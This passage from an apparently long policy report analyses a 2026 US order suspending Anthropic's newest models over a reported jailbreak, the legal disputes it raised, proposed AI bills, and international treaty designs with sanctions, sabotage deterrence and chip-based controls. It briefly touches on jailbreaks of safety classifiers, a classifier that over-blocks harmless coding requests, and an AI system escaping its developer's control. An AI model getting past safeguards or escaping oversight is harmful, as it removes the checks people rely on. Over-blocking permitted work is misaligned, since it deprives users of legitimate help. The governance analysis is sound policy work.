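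The government also objected to the jailbreak, and it had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If so, a rule against any jailbreak would penalize careful developers as often as careless ones, and, as in the earlier model, no penalty would give a developer a reason to take more care.

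The Commerce Department judged the case itself. Jeffrey Kessler, head of its export office, BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and said the department's testing centre, CAISI, carries out such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, taking a company off the Entity List needs a unanimous vote of several departments. The government presented its evidence verbally, and public accounts of it conflict, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026).

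Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its two newest models because of the order, though it could keep selling the older ones. The company did not quantify the loss in its statements. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated the effect on Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead. Its pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. By these estimates, the order mainly raised the risk of a very bad outcome. The order also hurt customers, although nobody had accused them of anything.

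To get relief, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company also promised government testers computing power for testing and research, and early access to important new models and their safeguards. Commerce never explained which of these steps were necessary, so another developer in the same position would not know what to offer.

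According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That is good evidence that the new version works, but the original order is harder to understand if the earlier version was also strong. The promises about future conduct are harder to check than a classifier, and their detailed terms remain secret.

A published scale for rating jailbreaks could supply part of the missing rule. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. The government could then commit to act only when a jailbreak scores above a certain threshold. The government would need its own experts to set that threshold, since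 the scale would apply to the companies drafting it.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

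The letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but it found no precedent for using it against every foreign person, whatever their country.

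Lawyers also dispute whether a model is controlled technology. Under the export rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit. But Fable's users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. He suggests that some of a model's answers might qualify instead, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

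The other dispute is whether remote use is an export. When someone in Canada sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only text comes back. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives also seems to have thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote use, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to grant it.

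Commerce could argue that giving foreign developers access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can extract the model's abilities through distillation. In response, Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software, the form of a program that computers run. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

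No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and that the models were "informational materials", which sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, as another analysis on Mondaq notes. Quick relief therefore ended the only known challenge, and Commerce remains free to try the same legal theory again.

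### Two accounts of the same three weeks

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the government turned to export controls only after persuasion had failed. The order then took less than three weeks to produce a stronger safeguard and a promise of early testing, much faster than Congress could have acted. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

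Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique had exposed a few software flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, which they argued took a useful tool away from defenders.

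The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how dangerous this jailbreak was, because the company named the models it had compared and the government published nothing to contradict it. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. A single-source report suggested that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. War on the Rocks argues that such disputes call for a permanent institution that can check any company's claims.

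Earlier conflicts between the government and Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. If other developers see the order as punishment for an earlier dispute, they will learn little from it about which safeguards they need.

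The order still seems to have influenced OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Drezner's work on threats predicts this kind of early success.

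Foreign users had not caused the shutdown and had no way to end it. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that an American power to turn off AI overnight would hurt the economies that depend on it and the companies that sell it, according to National Law Review. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) used the episode to argue for domestic AI. If allies switch to other suppliers, future American threats to cut off access will be less effective.

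The Center for Data Innovation also worries about developers' trust. If companies face recalls after they cooperate and report weaknesses, they may do less of both, and the government would learn about fewer problems.

### Why it worked so quickly

Anthropic was an unusually easy target. It is an American company, so Lutnick could threaten it with criminal penalties in American courts. His department could impose and lift the restriction alone, which made the promise of relief believable. Anthropic also had to give up little, only some convenience for its users, to recover its two newest products. In the earlier model, the value V of what it gave up was far below the loss C from the penalty.

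The closed weights mattered just as much, because Anthropic controlled access to both models and could shut them off within hours, then later add the new classifier for every user at once. If the models had been open-weight, anyone who already had a copy could have ignored the order and left the classifier out.

Lutnick had no comparable power over a foreign developer such as Moonshot. The United States can pressure such a company from outside but can't order it to take a model offline.

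The order also addressed only one danger, misuse by outsiders. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and the licence requirement did not stop its American employees from using the models or training new ones. A ban on foreign users would do little to prevent a system from escaping its developer's control.

### The bills before Congress

Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. By early December, Congress had three main proposals for such a power, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

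| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

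The SAFE AI Act would cover the danger that the June order missed, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit the inputs to AI development and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. The MONITOR Act would largely write into law the administration's existing practice of reviewing models before release.

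The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its Republican co-leader, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

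A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*. Anthropic could already shut its models down, but it could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a similar duty to verify users would have made the June order less disruptive. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, the only possible relief would be an end to any penalty for breaking it.

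A law could correct the June order's main weakness by stating in advance what evidence would get a blocked model released and who would hear an appeal. The SAFE AI Act could delay that benefit, because it would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, a developer could face a shutdown before the government had set the standards for ending it, as Anthropic did in June.

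## Sanctions and relief in proposed AI agreements

A law like the SAFE AI Act would bind developers in the United States but not their foreign rivals. Several researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would limit AI development in many countries. No government has adopted any of them. The proposals generally describe the limits in much more detail than the penalties, and they cover sanctions relief even less.

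### The fullest draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty's fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

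| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but within the bans | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a registered and monitored facility |

The cap on new models is so low that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025, and Kimi K3 is probably about twelve times over it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the cap, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could hardly break it by accident. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because it would allow more dangerous models under the same cap.

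A member that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. If doubts remain, the case goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection or ruling against itself.

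Article XII lets any member with credible evidence act alone, which avoids that veto. The member should normally begin with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. In an emergency, it can skip the milder steps. The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate against any that meets the draft's conditions.

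The draft treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A laboratory that overshot the cap by 10% would therefore fall under the same article as a government racing for dominance. To prevent an excessive response, the draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. But the member taking the action decides whether it meets those conditions, and the Council reviews that decision only afterwards.

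Article XII also applies to non-members. By default, members would also refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, though non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the coalition tightened the rules. In a companion essay, MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services developed outside the coalition. It also suggests rewarding countries that join with access to the coalition's computing clusters, and with technical help for poorer members.

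### What a returning state would get

The draft specifies when a member must end an attack, but no article sets a comparable test for lifting a trade restriction or an asset freeze. A member that uses force must publish the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

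Each government that imposed sanctions would therefore decide for itself when to lift them. A state considering compliance would have to guess what each government wanted, which lowers r, the chance of relief in the earlier model. The drafters could fix much of the problem by extending the duty to publish stopping conditions so that it also covers sanctions.

The draft comes closer to conditional relief in its rules on hardware, because owners know what they must fix and who will decide whether they have fixed it. If inspectors can't verify how a cluster is being used, its owner must switch it off, which implies that the owner may restart it once inspectors can verify its use. A chip factory that lacks proper monitoring must stop production until the coalition's technical body approves new arrangements.

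A state that leaves the agreement gets no sanctions relief. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Article XII afterwards.

### How other designs handle breaches

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it. The state concerned would have to halt a model's development only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. A developer could presumably resume work by convincing the institutes that it had reduced the risk, which is a clearer test for relief than MIRI's draft offers. But member states are responsible for enforcement, and the proposal includes no penalty for a government that refuses to impose a pause.

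The same paper reviews several plans to pool AI development. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for example, would allow models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only in a single multinational laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues discuss such laboratories as a reason to join an agreement, but a coalition could also suspend a violator's access to them. That access would be easy to withdraw, like rented computing, and the coalition could keep the model weights.

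Robert Trager and others propose something closer to a conditional sanction. An international organisation would certify countries that enforce its AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A country that lost its certificate could regain that trade by meeting the standards again. The incentive to comply would be strong only if the largest markets took part.

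Agreements could also work through the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two versions in *Part III* of a series on secure processors attached to AI chips. In a verification-based agreement, the processors prove what the chips have done, and governments punish breaches by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden jobs, and no state can change the rules alone. Either version could include operating licences that a government can withhold. If a country claimed to have lost some chips, the others could withhold the licences so that the missing chips no longer worked.

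Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on the threat of sabotage instead of sanctions. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that such a standoff may arise by default.

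| Design | Who judges a breach | Penalty | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China jointly, or any member acting alone | Loss of hardware, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Published conditions for force, but none for sanctions |
| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | A pause on the model | Evidence that the risk is acceptable |
| Certification | An international organisation | Restricted trade in AI products | Meeting the standards again |
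| Rules in chips | The chip, or whoever issues its licence | The chip refuses a job or stops working | A permitted job or a new licence |
| Threatened sabotage | Each rival | Cyberattacks, up to destroyed data centres | Each rival's own judgement |

Sabotage is a form of denial, so it can work even if the target never changes its mind. But a rival has to know when to strike, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A rival could fail to stop a project it had missed, or start a war over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. That is a good reason to prepare for such threats,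 but it does not make rival projects easier to observe. A state that fears attack also has more reason to hide its data centres, which would make inspections harder.

### A breach from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of a scheme would have to fit together. A group of countries bans training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. One of the smaller members hides 10,000 H100 chips at an undeclared site and starts training a model that will take three times that much compute. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run passes the cap on day 29 and finishes on day 88. In the timetable below, the five days for an explanation and one day for access come from MIRI, and the other delays are guesses.

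| Day | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Electricity records and an employee's tip raise suspicion | The state controls the power company, and nobody talks |
| 45 | The accused state gives its explanation | It claims to be mining cryptocurrency |
| 50 | Members approve an inspection | A friendly government blocks it |
| 51 | Inspectors enter the site | Staff have already removed the evidence |
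| 65 | Inspectors report a breach | Much of their evidence is secret, so some governments doubt it |
| 72 | Members stop selling chips to the state | A supplier delays for diplomatic reasons, or smugglers fill the gap |
| 88 | Training finishes | The state copies the model before anyone can seize it |

The ban on chip sales takes effect 16 days before the run ends but does not stop it, because the state already has the chips it needs. To stop the run, members would have to shut down the site remotely, persuade the state to stop, or use force. With 100,000 chips, training would have finished on day 9, a month before anyone became suspicious. With 1,000 chips, it would take more than two years, leaving plenty of time to impose a penalty, but satellites would probably miss such a small site.

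Members could act before the run passed the cap if they treated the undeclared cluster as a breach in itself, as MIRI's draft does. The sales ban would still mainly deter the next violation. Losing the 10,000 chips would cost the state about $310 million at the 2025 price. Most governments could afford that, so most of the penalty would have to come from losing future chips.

Relief could then follow in four steps:

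1. The state shuts down the site and lets inspectors stay. In return, it may rent computing power in supervised data centres abroad, which members can cut off at any time.
2. It moves the chips to a declared site and accounts for their purchase. Members let it replace chips that wear out.
3. Inspectors find no serious discrepancy for a year. Members resume normal sales in quarterly batches.
4. For five more years, members keep the penalty suspended instead of cancelling it. If one of them reports a new breach, sales stop after 30 days unless the others vote to continue them.

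The last step adapts the sanctions snapback from the Iran nuclear deal. Quarterly batches would avoid one of that deal's weaknesses, because members could withhold a single delivery over a late report and save the full ban for a serious breach.

Each step could still fail. The state might have more hidden chips or forged purchase records. If training had finished, the state could regain its chip supply while secretly keeping the model it broke the rules to build. But refusing all relief because of these risks would leave the state with no reason to admit inspectors.

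### When the violator is the United States or China

Under MIRI's draft, as at the UN, either country could block a ruling against itself and retaliate against governments that imposed sanctions unilaterally.

A reversed vote like the one in the Iran deal would solve part of the problem. If relief continued only when both countries agreed, either could end it for the other. But this would let either one wreck the agreement with a false accusation, and it wouldn't make other countries enforce the penalty. China and Russia, for example, rejected the snapback on Iran in 2025.

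Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, require approval from several countries to keep new chips running, or move key data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. These would work like ZTE's escrow payment, because a violator would lose something it had already put at risk. Neither government seems likely to give its rival such a switch while still expecting to win the race.

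Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could run with a licence from any one of several major states. This would protect chip owners if one government abused its power. But a major state could then license its own chips even if the others objected, so withholding licences would work only against smaller countries.

The most realistic penalty for a great power that breaks an agreement may be that its rival stops complying too. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine when that prospect would keep both sides in the agreement. If a state values winning the AI race about 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power, and leaving first would give it a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to make it stay.

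A simplified calculation gives a similar result. Let today's balance be worth 1 to the state, and let both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, leaving is worth

(1 − p) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − p).

This is less than 1 when p is above about 11%. But if the state values winning three times as much as today's balance, p must exceed about 56%. Agreement between great powers thus depends heavily on how dangerous their leaders believe the race is, and a government that sees little danger would leave.

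This calculation also explains why Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than rules locked into chips. Under a verification-based agreement, a state can respond at once if the other breaks the terms. With locked rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them can build a lead while its rival's chips remain restricted. However, retaliation restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

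### Would a coalition leak?

Countries outside an agreement could attract AI researchers, undercut companies that pay to comply, and host secret projects for members. MIRI replies that few of them could do much without advanced chips. A coalition that included the United States, China and their main suppliers would control almost every step in making those chips, and any chips outside the coalition would gradually wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from helping banned research abroad, and would fund safer work for former AI developers.

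The lower a coalition's compute cap, the fewer smuggled chips it could tolerate. At the speed assumed earlier, about 80 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. If Megaspeed's network moved 240,000 chips to China, as The Information estimated, those chips would be enough for 3,000 such projects, but for only 30 that reach a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A low cap leaves a larger safety margin, but it requires much tighter control of chips than the United States has achieved so far.

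MIRI's reply is strongest if China joins, because China would have its own reasons to stop smuggling and could withhold its chips from non-members. Without China, the coalition would face a country that already makes AI chips and has the engineers to use them.

### Relief that lasts and regulators that act

A state that gives up a lead in AI will want to know that sanctions relief is permanent. MIRI's draft offers little assurance of this, because the head of its technical body could immediately lower a training cap if waiting posed a security risk. The lower cap would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval, but in the meantime a state that had just returned to compliance could be in breach again without having done anything new.

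Rules built into chips could make sanctions relief more durable. If changing those rules required signatures from all or most members, no single government could withdraw relief it had promised, the way the United States did with Iran in 2018. But the same requirement would rule out a quick snapback of sanctions, because a state that resumed its violations could join its allies in withholding signatures.

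Governments may also protect their own companies. During China's air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local officials under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and enforcement improved only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI developer that brings a city jobs and prestige could expect similar protection. The United States has let other interests influence enforcement too, as when President Trump intervened for the Chinese company ZTE during trade talks. It would have even more reason to protect an American company.

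The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is especially vulnerable to this problem. Secrecy may mean that only a country's own safety institute gets full access to its models, so a government could pressure the testers who evaluate its leading developer. The paper suggests international inspections to reduce suspicion between states. MIRI's draft goes further by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A lenient national regulator could then not, by itself, let a company break the rules at a declared site, but foreign inspectors would still need help finding undeclared sites.

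### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed on any limit that sanctions could enforce. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. They set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views and contain no promise to restrict development.

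*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents the planned US-China channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

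In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the US-China AI dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared tests could eventually help the two governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

Trump and Xi came closer to a rule in Shenzhen that month, when they reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has published a definition of human involvement, a way to check for it or a penalty for violations. Checking would also be difficult, because an inspector would have to see how commanders use their systems.

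Neither Trump nor Xi has shown much interest in binding limits. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed careful watching. In Aarne and Petrie's model, leaders who see so little danger have little reason to give up a chance of winning.

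MIRI's *Summary* of its draft includes a gradual path in which the two governments set up a channel between senior officials early on. They would next disclose information about their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. If they reach that stage, they may need to keep incident reports separate from enforcement, because a government that expects sanctions for reporting an accident has good reason not to report it.
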